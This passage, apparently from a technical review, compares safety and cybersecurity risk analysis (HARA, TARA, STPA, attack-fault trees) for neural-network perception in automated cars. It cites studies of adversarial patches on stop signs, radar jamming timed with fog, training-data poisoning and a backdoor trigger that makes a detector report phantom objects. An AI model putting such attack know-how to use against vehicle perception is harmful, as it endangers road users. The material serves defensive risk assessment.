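A total of up to 13 points means high feasibility, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low, and 25 or more very low. Analysts can use this approach to distinguish easy physical attacks from hard ones, but the rating depends on who they assume the attacker is and how much the attacker already knows. Breier and Hou rated an attack that disturbs a chip with electromagnetic pulses, and it received all four ratings on the same chip under different assumptions about the attacker.

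### The combined workflow

Pavlitska and colleagues assume a car at Level 3 or above and concentrate on its camera perception. Their workflow has six steps:

1. The analyst defines one item for both methods. Here it is a perception module that takes camera images and passes a list of objects, or a labelled map of the image, to the planning software.
2. On the safety side, the analyst works out how each limitation of the network could degrade this function. On the security side, the analyst lists six assets and keeps the three that the limitations affect directly, namely the sensor data, the network's behaviour and its outputs. Each gets a security goal.
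3. The analyst writes down the hazards for HARA and the threat scenarios for TARA.
4. HARA rates each hazard for severity, exposure and controllability, while TARA rates each threat for impact and feasibility.
5. These ratings give an ASIL for each hazard and a risk level for each threat.
6. The analyst derives safety goals from the hazards and decides how to treat each security risk.

The novelty lies mainly in the shared item and in running the steps in parallel. Neither method changes internally.

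The limitations come from *Strategy to Increase the Safety of a DNN-based Perception for HAD Systems* (Sämann, Schlicht and Hüger, 2020). A network lacks generalization if it does badly on data unlike its training data, and it lacks robustness if perturbations such as sensor noise degrade its performance. It lacks efficiency if it needs too much time or memory, and explainability if people cannot follow its internal workings. A detector's output lacks plausibility if, for example, it includes a pedestrian of physically impossible size.

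The table lists the main safety ratings beside the security ratings. Pavlitska and colleagues rate security risk as low, medium or high instead of using the values 1 to 5.

| Limitation | Hazard | Main safety rating | Threat | Security risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generalization | The car misses objects in unfamiliar conditions and collides | Fatal injury possible | An unseen object makes the network fail | High, with medium feasibility |
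| Efficiency | Slow perception delays braking or steering | C3, no timely override by the driver | Fast-changing scenes slow the network | Medium, with medium feasibility |
| Explainability | Failure modes stay hidden during operation | C3, driver unaware of the malfunction | Misclassifications go unnoticed because nobody can trace them | Medium, with medium feasibility |
| Plausibility | False obstacles trigger wrong manoeuvres | C2, driver can possibly regain control | An inconsistent object causes wrong control decisions | Medium, with low feasibility |
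| Robustness | Crafted inputs cause a crash or a missed detection | C3, no driver to fall back on at Level 4 and above | A sticker on a vehicle makes it look like empty road | High, with medium feasibility |

The efficiency and robustness rows each cover more than one threat. Delayed transmission of the outputs is a low risk. Poisoning the training data with manipulated images is a high risk with high feasibility.

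### Why plausibility looks minor for safety

Pavlitska and colleagues describe the safety impact as relatively low and the security risk as higher for only one limitation, plausibility. In ordinary driving, a false obstacle makes the car brake or swerve for no reason, and an attentive driver can possibly correct it. Rating controllability as C2 instead of C3 lowers the ASIL by one level if severity and exposure stay the same. But an attacker could produce the false obstacle when a lorry is close behind. The car's fault monitoring might not react, because the camera works and the network may assign high confidence to its output.

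This reasoning is sound, but the ratings in the table differ partly because the plausibility rating is based on having a driver who can intervene, and the robustness rating on having none. A Level 3 driver may be looking away, and a Level 4 car may have nobody at the controls. If the plausibility row used C3, as Brewer and colleagues did for every hazard at Levels 4 and 5, its ASIL would rise by one level and much of the difference would disappear.

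The low feasibility rating is also lenient, because Pavlitska and colleagues justify it as "detectable if monitored". A HARA has to leave out such a monitor, so the row's safety rating assumes a car without a plausibility check, while its security rating assumes a car with one. Without the check, the attack would presumably be easier and the security risk higher.

The security goal in this row, "reject implausible inputs", goes further than Sämann and colleagues' definition. A pedestrian who appears to float above the road is an implausible output, and the planning software can reasonably treat it as unreliable. A mattress standing upright in the lane is a strange input but a real obstacle. If engineers took the goal literally, the car could ignore the mattress because of its shape.

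### A missed stop sign in both schemes

The example of a car missing a stop sign, either because of fog or because someone altered the sign, shows how the rating schemes differ. The ratings are illustrative and assume a Level 4 car at a junction with cross traffic.

In HARA, the hazard is that the car enters the junction without stopping. A side impact could kill, so the severity is S3. Cars approach stop signs all the time, so the exposure is E4, and with nobody at the controls the controllability is C3. These ratings add up to 10, which gives ASIL D. Fog and stickers don't affect the rating, because exposure refers to how often the car approaches such a junction. Read this way, HARA already covers both causes, and the detector needs the strictest treatment whatever makes it fail.

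A problem arises when the analyst includes the cause of a failure in the situation being rated. Suppose tests show that the detector misses stop signs only in thick fog, or only when the paint has peeled in one unusual pattern. The analyst may then rate exposure by how often those conditions occur, which ISO 21448 encourages. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) points out that a note in the standard describes exposure as the "probability of encountering triggering conditions", although the standard never formally redefines the term. Rating thick fog as E2 lowers the ASIL to B, and rating the peeling pattern as E1 lowers it to A.

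Now suppose someone reproduces the pattern on a sign at a busy junction. The pattern is still very rare in the country as a whole, but every car with the same detector meets it on every approach to this junction until somebody replaces the sign. Changing E1 to E4 would raise the ASIL from A to D, but the analyst has no data to support E4, since nobody knows whether anyone will ever reproduce the pattern. Gallina, Montecchi and colleagues write in *Multi-concern Dependability-centered Assurance via Qualitative and Quantitative Co-analysis* that engineers can estimate the exposure of a hazardous event but not that of an attack, which is why ISO/SAE 21434 has them rate feasibility instead.

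In TARA, the impact is severe, and the risk value depends on the feasibility. If the analyst treats the altered sign as a physical attack, the simplest approach gives very low feasibility and a risk value of 2. But the attacker touches only the sign, not the car, so an analyst could instead count this as an adjacent position, which would give medium feasibility and a risk value of 4.

Attack potential gives a wider range. An expert who needed up to six months to find a working pattern, using public information, standard equipment and an easily reached sign, would score 24 points. That means low feasibility and a risk value of 3. Once the pattern is public, a proficient person might copy it within a week and score 5 points, which means high feasibility and a risk value of 5.

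| Case | Ratings | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Car misses a stop sign, whatever the cause | S3, E4, C3 | ASIL D |
| Car misses it only in thick fog | S3, E2, C3 | ASIL B |
| Car misses it only with a rare pattern of wear | S3, E1, C3 | ASIL A |
| First attacker develops the same pattern | Severe impact, 24 points | Risk value 3 |
| Second attacker copies the published pattern | Severe impact, 5 points | Risk value 5 |

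The last three rows could describe the same image of the same sign. Working alone, the safety team would give the problem the lowest ASIL and might spend little on it. The security team might give it the highest risk value, or 2 if it used the simplest approach. This difference is probably the strongest practical reason for a joint analysis, because a low exposure rating is reassuring only if nobody can cause the situation on purpose.

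It would be a mistake to convert an ASIL into a risk value, or the reverse. An ASIL sets how strictly engineers must develop and check a function, while a risk value leads to a decision about treatment, and there is no fixed conversion between them. It would be safer to rate severity and controllability once for the missed sign, keep exposure and feasibility in separate columns, and base the amount of work on whichever column is more worrying. The analyst would then not have to invent a frequency for attacks.

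Engineers could also follow Yan and Yin, who want attacks to be partly a SOTIF concern, and list an adversarial patch as one more triggering condition for the missed stop sign. Fog and the patch would then come under a single hazard. This would keep the causes in one list, but engineers would again have to ask how likely the car is to encounter the patch.

TARA also has no counterpart to controllability. If an attentive Level 2 driver could easily brake for the missed sign, HARA would lower the rating but TARA would not. *TARA 2.0 for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Benyahya, Collen and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier attempts to close this gap. In TARA+, the impact rating accounts for the driver's ability to intervene, which does not help when a car has no driver. THARA includes controllability in a joint analysis of threats and hazards, but Benyahya and colleagues criticise it and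 similar joint models for lacking concrete demonstrations. Their own method excludes safety assessment to concentrate on cybersecurity and privacy.

### How far to trust the ratings

Pavlitska and colleagues say they assigned the risk levels by their own judgement, without incident data or a panel of experts. This matters more because such judgements seem to be inconsistent. Benyahya and colleagues cite a workshop in which the experts' experience and cultural background influenced HARA results. Breier and Hou cite complaints from within the industry that analysts understand "window of opportunity" very differently. The model in *Integrating of Attack Patterns and Threat Modeling to Support Security Analysis* gave a spoofed Bluetooth signal a risk value of 3, while the standard's example gives 4.

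Some of the feasibility ratings are not based on an attacker's effort. Both generalization threats get medium feasibility because they involve a "rare input". Rarity describes how often the input occurs naturally, so the analysts have in effect rated exposure instead of feasibility. An object that cars rarely meet by chance may be very easy to place in front of one. On the attack potential scale, leaving an odd object in the road would need little time, no expertise and no special equipment, so its feasibility would be high. The overall rating in the table is already high and would not change, but on the standard's scale, with severe impact, the risk value would rise from 4 to 5.

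Two other entries have the same weakness. The reason given for explainability is a "traceability gap", which names the flaw in the network, and the reason for delayed outputs is an "internal issue". Including the two generalization threats, four of the nine feasibility ratings rest on something other than what an attacker would need. The robustness entries are better because they refer to physical access, physical proximity and how easily someone could inject training data. But "easy injection" is only an assertion, since the difficulty of inserting images into a manufacturer's training set depends on where the images come from and who checks them. In step 2, Pavlitska and colleagues also set aside the training pipeline as an asset that the limitations do not directly affect, yet their highest feasibility rating is for an attack on the training data.

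The safety analysis contains the opposite mistake. Its hazard for robustness is misclassification caused by "crafted adversarial inputs", which is actually a threat scenario. The analyst must therefore assign an exposure class to an attack, which Gallina and colleagues consider impossible. Natural perturbations also have no robustness hazard of their own. Sensor noise is Sämann and colleagues' first example of a robustness problem, but it has no row in the safety table. Readers therefore cannot compare how serious poor robustness is when the cause is accidental and when it is deliberate, although the workflow was supposed to make this possible. A neutral wording, such as "small changes in the input cause a missed detection", would have let both methods start from the same failure mode.

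HARA may not be the right safety method here, since ISO limits it to malfunctions. A network that has never learned to recognise an overturned lorry is arguably performing as built, so the problem belongs to SOTIF. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) shows what HARA alone can miss, using a Level 2 feature that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on suitable roads. Perception software decides whether a road is suitable, and an error may switch the feature on when the driver still needs to steer. HARA rated this hazard only QM because the driver remains responsible. A SOTIF analysis of the same feature found a hazard with S2 and C2 that needed further risk assessment.

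Their case involves no attacker, but it matters for security too. A manufacturer that treats a QM rating as proof that a component is harmless may never test it thoroughly, and the security team would then not know about the component's weaknesses. A joint workflow would be stronger if it ran SOTIF analysis and TARA in parallel and used HARA only for real malfunctions.

The efficiency row is the best example of what the combined workflow might find that separate analyses would miss. A safety engineer might measure how long the network takes on busy streets, but would have little reason to test scenes that change much faster than traffic does, such as rapidly flickering lights. An engineer who also considers the security half of the row might think of such a test. But Pavlitska and colleagues did not run it, and they did not compare their list with lists from two separate teams. The workflow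 is therefore best used to generate test ideas, with the ratings as a rough first ranking.

### Safety cases and approval rules

A manufacturer eventually has to use its ratings and test results to argue that the car is safe and secure. ISO 26262 requires a safety case and ISO/SAE 21434 a cybersecurity case, as Gallina and colleagues point out, so a carmaker can end up with two structured arguments about the same detector. They propose connecting the two arguments through a shared model of how failures spread. In their example, an attacker feeds false data into the car's camera inputs. The error passes through the vehicle computer to the engine and steering and causes loss of control, as it would if a camera had broken. From this model, engineers can generate one fault tree, a diagram of everything that can lead to the hazard, that includes both broken cameras and attacks.

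For the missed stop sign, the two kinds of branch would need different evidence. Measured failure rates could support a claim about fog. For an altered sign, the manufacturer could only say which alterations it had tested, how much effort they took and which risks it had decided to retain. Under ISO/SAE 21434, a manufacturer that retains a risk because of an assumption records its reasoning as a cybersecurity claim, which it can then monitor. If someone published a working pattern, the risk value in the stop-sign example could rise from 3 to 5 overnight, and the manufacturer would have to reopen the argument even though the car had not changed.

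Pavlitska and colleagues consider ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification on road vehicle safety and artificial intelligence, the most comprehensive guidance on the risks of machine learning. It recommends redundancy, robustness testing and data augmentation (training on modified copies of images). Abbaspour and colleagues say it complements ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 for safety-critical components that contain an AI model. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, comes closer to a joint argument. It lists vulnerability to adversarial inputs among the problems of neural networks and requires a rigorous justification of safety claims.

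Unlike those two documents, UN Regulation 155 is legally binding in the countries that apply it. To get type approval, the official permission to sell a vehicle model, a manufacturer needs a cybersecurity management system and a risk assessment of the vehicle. The management system's certificate must be renewed every three years, according to Benyahya and colleagues. An annex lists threats that the assessment must consider. Among these, Breier and Hou mention the extraction of cryptographic keys, debugging ports left over from development and the manipulation of electronic hardware. All of these concern the car's own electronics, so an altered road sign fits poorly among them, as it does with the definitions in ISO/SAE 21434.

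The approval rules for automated driving also separate natural causes from deliberate ones. UN Regulation 157, adopted in 2020 for automated lane keeping, lists fog, rain, shadows and sunlight among the disturbances that manufacturers must address under operational safety. For attacks, it refers manufacturers to Regulation 155. A manufacturer can comply with both regulations without checking whether a shadow and an attacker's sticker cause errors through the same weakness.

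The EU AI Act is the exception, at least in its wording. As adopted in 2024, its Article 15 covers both kinds of cause by requiring high-risk AI systems to withstand errors and faults in their environment as well as inputs designed to make a model fail. Pavlitska and colleagues count automated driving among the high-risk applications subject to the Act's requirements. However, Article 2 exempts type-approved vehicles from most of the Act, and the Commission only has to take the requirements into account when it writes new vehicle rules. A requirement for cars to withstand both kinds of cause would therefore have to come from those rules.

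## Tracing how accidents and attacks lead to the same unsafe action

HARA and TARA help engineers rate failures they have already identified. To find failures, engineers can start from something the car must never do, such as fail to brake for a pedestrian, and work backwards to its possible causes. System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology proposed, works this way. It suits a joint assessment because analysts consider causes only in the last step, where they can list accidents and attacks together. In practice, most joint versions list attacks alongside broken components but leave out the weather.

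### From a loss to its causes

Older methods analyze how individual parts fail. In fault tree analysis, engineers start with an accident and work down to the combinations of failures that could produce it. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), they start with each part and work up to the effects of its failure. Both methods can miss accidents in which every part works as designed, for example when a working camera sends an accurate picture of thick fog and the detector doesn't find the pedestrian in it.

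Analysts who use STPA treat an accident as a loss of control instead. Zhong, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Research on functional safety design for passenger vehicles based on STPA*, describe four steps, with automatic emergency braking as an example:

1. The analysts define the losses they want to prevent, such as injuries, and the hazards that lead to them, such as driving too close to the car in front. Each hazard gives a safety constraint, in this case a minimum distance.
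2. They draw the control structure, a diagram of the controller, the brakes, the moving car and the sensors, with arrows for commands and feedback.
3. They list the unsafe control actions. A command can be unsafe because the controller fails to give it, gives it when it causes harm, gives it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or ends it too early or too late.
4. They look for scenarios that could cause each unsafe control action, such as wrong sensor data, flawed software, delayed feedback or human error.

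*Safety and Security Analysis of AEB for L4 Autonomous Vehicle Using STPA* (Sharma, Flores et al., 2019) applies these steps to a Level 4 car. In its first unsafe control action, the emergency system does not command braking when an obstacle is closer than the distance at which the system must intervene. This distance depends on speed, weather and road surface, so rain can cause the unsafe action by lengthening the stopping distance as well as by delaying detection.

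Sharma and colleagues considered writing separate reports on safety and security but wrote one because each kind of problem can lead to the other. False data from a speed sensor could cause a crash. Conversely, a delayed sensor message could keep the brakes on after the danger has passed, and the needless stop could reveal personal information about the occupants. However, they assumed that components are well maintained, which presumably excludes a dirty lens from their analysis.

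### Adding an attacker to the list

The security version of the method, STPA-Sec, dates from 2013. STPA-Sec keeps the four steps and adds threats and vulnerabilities to the last one, according to *Complying with ISO 26262 and ISO/SAE 21434* (Yufeng Li, Wenqi Liu and colleagues, 2024). A later version, STPA-SafeSec, also connects the abstract control diagram to the car's physical components, so that analysts can see where an attacker could get in.

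Other researchers extended the older safety methods. *Comparison of Safety and Security analysis techniques*, by Cioroaica, Kar and Sorokos, compares several of these extensions on a platoon, a line of connected vehicles that drive close together at the same speed. In failure mode, vulnerabilities and effects analysis (FMVEA), introduced in 2014, analysts list threat modes as well as failure modes. For a camera, a failure mode might be a missing image, and a threat mode might be a forged one. Because analysts examine the system one component at a time, they can miss threats to the system as a whole.

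Security-aware hazard analysis and risk assessment (SAHARA), from 2015, combines HARA with STRIDE. STRIDE is a checklist of six kinds of attack on computer systems: spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. Cioroaica and colleagues found SAHARA's risk ratings sophisticated but found no clear guidance on how to look for threats. The checklist, like the definitions in ISO/SAE 21434, fits an altered road sign only loosely.

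### The emergency braking case

Yufeng Li and colleagues merged STPA with the early design phase of ISO 26262 and ISO/SAE 21434. They tried the combined method on an emergency braking system with a camera and LiDAR. They count harm to people, damage to the vehicle and leaks of sensitive data as losses. They include the driver in the control structure because a person still has to watch the road in rain or where markings are unclear.

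They found six unsafe braking actions by the car, four by the driver and three insecure actions involving software updates. For example, the driver may fail to brake because the dashboard wrongly shows that the assistance system is working. An analyst who looked only at the car's electronics could miss this scenario, because the display fault causes harm only by misleading the driver.

A "loss scenario tree" lays out the possible causes of an unsafe action in four layers. The unsafe action is at the top, and the second layer lists the components that could produce it. The third layer divides the causes for each component into the six STRIDE threat categories and a seventh category, failure. The bottom layer traces how each attack or fault reaches the component.

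Yufeng Li and colleagues work through a tree for needless braking, when the obstacle is still at a safe distance. In one branch, false light pulses make the LiDAR report an obstacle that does not exist. In another, strong light overwhelms the LiDAR. Further branches lead through the car's network to the brake controller. They give the unsafe action an ASIL of C and a security risk of 4 out of 5, using one matrix for both. The matrix derives the ASIL from attack feasibility, although an ASIL normally depends on exposure.

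The tree has a more serious gap for a joint assessment of perception. Its "failure" category covers ageing hardware and design flaws, so fog has no obvious place in it. The attacks described in detail also target the car's sensors and network rather than the scene in front of it. An eighth category, for conditions that make a working component perform badly, would let analysts include fog alongside the attacks.

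*A fusion safety and security analysis framework for intelligent and connected vehicles* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to this. It analyses a hypothetical adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set speed and distance. The analysis relates component faults, cyberattacks and performance limits, such as poor images in low light, to three unsafe manoeuvres: unintended acceleration, unintended braking and unintentionally holding the same speed.

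### When the car does not command braking

Yufeng Li and colleagues also list the opposite unsafe action, in which the car is too close to an obstacle and does not command braking. They do not work out its causes, but the tree is easy to sketch for a car that relies on a camera. The controller does not command braking because a pedestrian is missing from its list of objects, and the pedestrian is missing because the detector's score stayed below its threshold. Either fog or an adversarial patch can cause the low score, and the steps that follow are the same in both cases.

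Shimizu, Suzuki and colleagues include a patch of this kind among the attacks in *Evaluation Framework for Performance Limitation of Autonomous Systems under Sensor Attack* (2021). They adapted the SOTIF process of finding hazardous scenarios and reducing their risk, reasoning that an attack limits a sensor's performance, as fog does. For a car with emergency braking, they identified 21 unsafe control actions and 15 hazard scenarios. They then sorted published attacks on cameras, radar and LiDAR into 11 types by effect and linked these to the hazards, producing 102 attack scenarios.

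Shimizu and colleagues simulated some of these scenarios. In one, a car was travelling at 25 km/h when a pedestrian stepped out from behind parked vehicles while a transmitter 30 metres ahead jammed the car's radar. With radar alone, the car detected the pedestrian only when it had almost reached them, and it crashed. When the car also used its camera, it stopped safely.

This result suggests a failure that needs both a natural cause and an attack. Suppose that the car brakes if either sensor detects the pedestrian, that thick fog blinds the camera and that jamming blinds the radar:

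| Situation | Camera | Radar | Braking command |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thick fog | Misses the pedestrian | Detects the pedestrian | Yes |
| Jamming on a clear day | Detects the pedestrian | Misses the pedestrian | Yes |
| Jamming in thick fog | Misses the pedestrian | Misses the pedestrian | No |

A safety team that tested the car in fog would conclude that the radar makes up for the camera, and a security team that tested it under jamming would conclude the reverse. Both would be right, but the car would still hit the pedestrian if fog and jamming occurred together. Shimizu and colleagues simulated a version of the jamming case but reported no run in fog, so the collision in the combined case is a prediction from the assumed design. It is still the clearest reason to put both kinds of cause into one tree.

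### An attacker who waits for fog

Analysts can combine natural causes and attacks in an attack-fault tree, which Kumar and Stoelinga proposed in 2017. An OR gate in such a tree means that any one of the causes below it is enough, and an AND gate means that all of them have to occur together. The third case in the table is an AND gate with fog (*F*) and jamming (*J*) below it. Its probability is

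P(*F* and *J*) = P(*F*) × P(*J* | *F*)

where P(*J* | *F*) is the probability of jamming when there is fog. If the two causes are independent, this is the same as P(*J*), and analysts can simply multiply the two rates. Suppose that a junction is foggy 2% of the time and that someone jams radars there 1% of the time. Multiplication gives 0.02%.

An attacker who knows that the camera would keep the car safe on a clear day has a reason to wait for fog. If all the jamming takes place in fog, P(*J* | *F*) rises from 1% to 50%, and both causes are present 1% of the time. The true probability is then 50 times the calculated one, even though fog and jamming are no more common overall. The calculation multiplies the separate probabilities of fog and jamming, which is safe only if the attacker ignores the weather.

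Xingyu Li, Qi Liu and Yufeng Li (2025), in *Modeling the Interdependent Coupling of Safety and Security*, address the same mathematical problem for connected vehicles. They replace multiplication with a copula, a function that combines two separate probabilities into a joint one for a chosen strength of dependence:

P(both failures by time *t*) = *C*(*F*ₛ(*t*), *F*ₐ(*t*))

Here *F*ₛ is the probability of a hardware fault by time *t*, *F*ₐ is the probability of a successful attack by then, and *C* is the copula. They prove for one common type of copula that the joint probability rises with the correlation. In one simulation of a driver assistance system, the probability of a fault within 200 hours was 5.9% and that of a successful attack was 44.1%. The joint probability depended strongly on the correlation between them:

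| Correlation | Probability of both failures |
|---|---|
| −0.65 | 0.20% |
| 0 (independent) | 2.59% |
| 0.27 | 3.85% |
| 0.65 | 5.43% |

At a correlation of 0.65, the joint probability is about twice what multiplying the two separate probabilities gives. It cannot rise much further, because two failures can't occur together more often than the rarer one occurs. The correlation can also be negative, for instance if an attack makes the car switch to a backup system. Xingyu Li and colleagues also found that delaying a security patch raises the risk. In one example, releasing it after 48 hours instead of 24 doubled the joint probability by hour 200.

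The figures illustrate the mathematics but are of little use for judging the safety of real cars. Xingyu Li and colleagues note that no dataset records attacks and faults occurring together in the same component, so they had to choose the correlations. They based the growth in attack attempts on a hacking competition in which 48 teams made 161,559 attempts in the first 56 hours. No team succeeded in the time allowed, so the model's initial success rate of 3 in 100,000 per attempt is also an assumption.

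Their model also leaves out weather, which could well be more strongly correlated with attacks than component failures are. An attacker can see fog or read a forecast, but usually cannot tell that a component inside a passing car is about to fail. A copula would still require a number for how strongly the attacker's choices depend on the weather, and nobody has one. It would be more useful to calculate the probability that the car fails to brake given that someone jams its radar in fog. In the example this probability is 100%, which is reason enough to change the design.

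Sun and colleagues' score for an unsafe manoeuvre has a related weakness. It multiplies the sum of the natural causes by the system's vulnerability to attack, so making natural failures rarer would lower the score even for an attack that needs no natural failure and remains just as easy. A separate term for attacks that work on their own would avoid this.

### Safety measures that help or obstruct security

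Once analysts have found the causes, engineers choose countermeasures. A measure against accidents can change how well the car resists attacks. *Collaborative Analysis Framework of Safety and Security for Autonomous Vehicles* (Cui, Sabaliauskaite and colleagues, 2019) lists four possible relations between safety and security measures. The examples of reinforcement, antagonism and independence below come from that paper.

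- **Reinforcement:** An extra radar, fitted in case the LiDAR breaks down, also gives the car another source of data when someone attacks the LiDAR.
- **Antagonism:** Encryption that keeps sensor data private can restrict the access that software needs to combine data from several sensors.
- **Conditional dependency:** A manufacturer can send out new software for a detector that misses pedestrians in fog, but this improves safety only if the car can check that the update is genuine.
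- **Independence:** The extra radar neither helps nor hinders the authentication of LiDAR data.

Cui and colleagues found reinforcement and conditional dependency hard to tell apart in some situations, so their own model treats both as "complement". The model also leaves out failures caused by weather and road conditions.

Security requirements often conflict with the need to reduce delays. Yufeng Li and colleagues compared four security requirements, including encryption and intrusion detection, with three requirements to reduce delays in the car's data processing and communication, and marked a conflict in six of the twelve pairs. Encryption and authentication would not stop an attack that uses a patch on a road sign, because the camera would be sending a genuine image of the altered sign.

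To avoid braking for false detections, tracking software accepts an object only after the sensors have detected it several times. Shimizu and colleagues simulated two settings for this check, one requiring two detections in two measurements and the other nine in twelve. Under radar jamming, the car crashed less often with the faster setting, but it sometimes braked too soon. If the sensors took 20 measurements a second, nine detections would take at least 0.35 seconds longer than two, and a car at 25 km/h would travel another 2.4 metres in that time. A safety team could choose the slower setting to prevent needless braking without knowing that it makes jamming more dangerous.

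### Does a joint analysis find more causes?

Yufeng Li and colleagues write that their method can identify a wider range of causes than the others they considered, but their evidence is weak. They support the claim with a table of features, such as whether a method includes human interaction and a threat model, and do not count the causes that each method found in the same braking system.

Shimizu and colleagues count 102 attack scenarios, but these are not all different failure modes, since many could end with the car failing to detect the same pedestrian. The count is large partly because they link each type of attack to several hazards. They also had no separate safety and security analyses of the same car to compare the count with.

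The evidence that STPA finds hazards is stronger. Zhong and colleagues cite a comparison on autonomous vehicles in which STPA revealed many types of failure, including some that involved several systems at once, and a nuclear power study in which it found all the hazard scenarios that other techniques had already identified. But because these studies compare STPA with fault trees or FMEA, they do not show that one joint analysis finds more than a safety team and a security team that both use STPA and talk to each other.

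A fair test would give the same car to a joint team and to two separate teams with the same total hours, then check in simulation which of their scenarios occur. The limit on hours would matter because methods differ in how much effort they take. Cioroaica and colleagues cite a study of an autonomous boat in which STPA-Sec took almost twice as much effort as FMVEA. They also expect STPA-Sec's results to vary most from one team to another, so the result of a single trial could easily reflect the team's skill rather than the quality of the method.

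## Tests that measure both kinds of robustness side by side

If fog and attacks mislead detectors through the same weakness, a detector that handles fog well should also handle attacks well. Researchers can check this by testing the same models on natural perturbations and attacks separately. They usually imitate natural perturbations by editing clean sensor data, and call the edits corruptions. So far, the results vary with the models compared. In one group of five models, the ranking under corruption partly matches the ranking under attack, but the largest comparison of object detectors found no correlation between the two.

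### Safety2Drive

*Safety2Drive* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a library of 70 test items for CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. The items follow standards and consumer test programmes such as ISO 34504 and Euro NCAP. Each can run normally, with corrupted camera or LiDAR data, or with an attack. The experiments used ten variations of each of eight items, including a pedestrian who suddenly crosses the road, a stationary obstacle and a car that cuts in.

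The tests measured how well a camera detector (YOLOv5) and a LiDAR detector (PointPillars) found cars. Average precision, the measure used, runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a detector misses cars or reports cars that aren't there. All corruptions had severity 3 on a scale of 1 to 5. The digital attacks, which alter the sensor data directly, were the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which changes the data in a single step, and projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes several smaller steps. The table gives averages over the six items that have results of both kinds.

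| Condition | Camera detector | LiDAR detector |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.86 | 0.63 |
| Snow | 0.20 | 0.49 |
| Rain | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| Fog | 0.44 | 0.25 |
| Strong sunlight | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| FGSM attack | 0.37 | 0.16 |
| PGD attack | 0.61 | 0.16 |

Across the four weather conditions and three kinds of noise, the LiDAR detector kept 69% of its clean score on average and the camera detector kept 43%. Under the two attacks, the LiDAR detector kept 27% and the camera detector kept 57%. Ranking the detectors by the corruption results alone would therefore give the wrong order for the attacks. But changes to pixels and changes to laser points have no common unit, so the attacks on the LiDAR detector may have been stronger.

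The camera detector's score of 0.61 under PGD is also suspicious, because PGD repeats the kind of step that FGSM takes once and should normally do at least as much damage. Its effect was weaker than FGSM's, which suggests that its settings were poorly suited to this detector. A better-tuned attack would probably lower the score.

Li and colleagues also simulated two physical attacks on the camera detector. Over all eight items, a printed patch lowered average precision from 0.90 to 0.72, and camouflage painted over a whole car lowered it to 0.74. The attacks worked in different driving situations. The patch cut the score from 0.84 to 0.38 with an oncoming car, where the camouflage had little effect. The camouflage cut it from 0.99 to 0.49 in right turns, where the patch had no effect.

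In a backdoor attack, someone plants altered examples in the training data so that the detector makes a chosen mistake when a trigger pattern appears. This attack made the detector report objects that did not exist. Average precision fell from 0.81 to 0.52, and from 0.74 to 0.16 at the stationary obstacle. A weather test has little chance of finding such a failure, because fog is unlikely to contain the trigger.

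The attacks also reduced a lane detector's average accuracy, from 0.92 to 0.84 under PGD and to 0.74 under FGSM. In left turns, FGSM reduced its accuracy to 0.32. There are no corruption results for the lane detector to compare with these.

Finally, Li and colleagues tested four complete driving systems on the eight items. The driving score multiplies the percentage of the route completed by a factor that shrinks with each collision or traffic offence. LMDrive, which uses a language model, had the highest reported average at 63.8, although its eight individual scores average 68.3. The other three systems scored between 49 and 54. LMDrive committed no offences, but a car that stops and stays there also commits none, and LMDrive completed only 2% of the route when a pedestrian crossed or a car cut in.

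These results are for the standard scenarios, so they don't show whether a system that can drive through snow can also drive past an adversarial patch. Few studies could fill this gap. *AD²* (2026), which attacks complete driving systems in simulation, describes research on attacks in closed-loop tests as very limited. In these tests, the system's outputs steer the car, which changes what the system sees next.

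### Rankings under corruption and under attack

Comparing several models can show more than comparing two. Kendall's tau measures how well two rankings of the models agree. It is the share of all model pairs that the rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in the opposite order, so it is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for a complete reversal.

Model rankings differ even between natural conditions. *GWMDriveVLA* (2026) ranks 11 driving models on clean images and again under each of nine corruptions. Kendall's tau between the clean and corrupted rankings was 0.85 for noise and overexposure but only 0.38 for snow, where 17 of the 55 pairs of models changed order. One model fell from sixth to last in fog and snow, and another rose from seventh to second in snow. Describing a model as robust to weather is therefore imprecise, even before considering attacks.

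*RESBev* (Zhuo, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on both kinds of perturbation. Each model combines six camera views into a map of the area around the car. The scores below are the percentage overlap between the vehicles on this map and the real ones, averaged over seven natural corruptions and three digital attacks.

| Model | Clean | Natural corruptions | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
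| DiffBEV | 38.9 | 29.5 | 27.7 |
| BEVFormer | 46.7 | 26.0 | 19.3 |
| GaussianLSS | 42.8 | 18.1 | 7.9 |
| SimpleBEV | 55.7 | 17.3 | 12.2 |
| LSS | 33.0 | 9.6 | 9.4 |

The model rankings under natural corruptions and under attack, in the last two columns, have a Kendall's tau of 0.6. The same two models lead both, but GaussianLSS drops from third under natural corruptions to last under attack. This correlation is the best evidence here that models robust to one tend to be robust to the other, but it is weak, because five models in random order would agree at least this well about 12% of the time. Clean scores have a tau of 0 with each of these columns, so they don't help predict either ranking.

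Li and colleagues made a similar comparison earlier in 2025, as part of the framework in which they also criticised attack research for stopping at the network's output. They tested two camera detectors, FCOS3D and PGD-Det, on 11 natural shifts and three attacks. (PGD-Det is unrelated to the PGD attack.) Averaged over the natural shifts, the detectors had nearly the same mean average precision, 11.9% for FCOS3D and 12.2% for PGD-Det. Under the PGD attack, FCOS3D fell to 3.9%, while PGD-Det scored 19.6%.

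Results from the other attacks contradict the impression that the weather tests missed a large difference in security. The simpler FGSM attack reduced PGD-Det to 8.8%, and Carlini and Wagner's C&W attack reduced both detectors to under 3%. PGD-Det's errors were apparently just harder for one attack to find, as with the broken defences in Ford and colleagues' tests. A ranking based on a single attack can easily be wrong for this reason.

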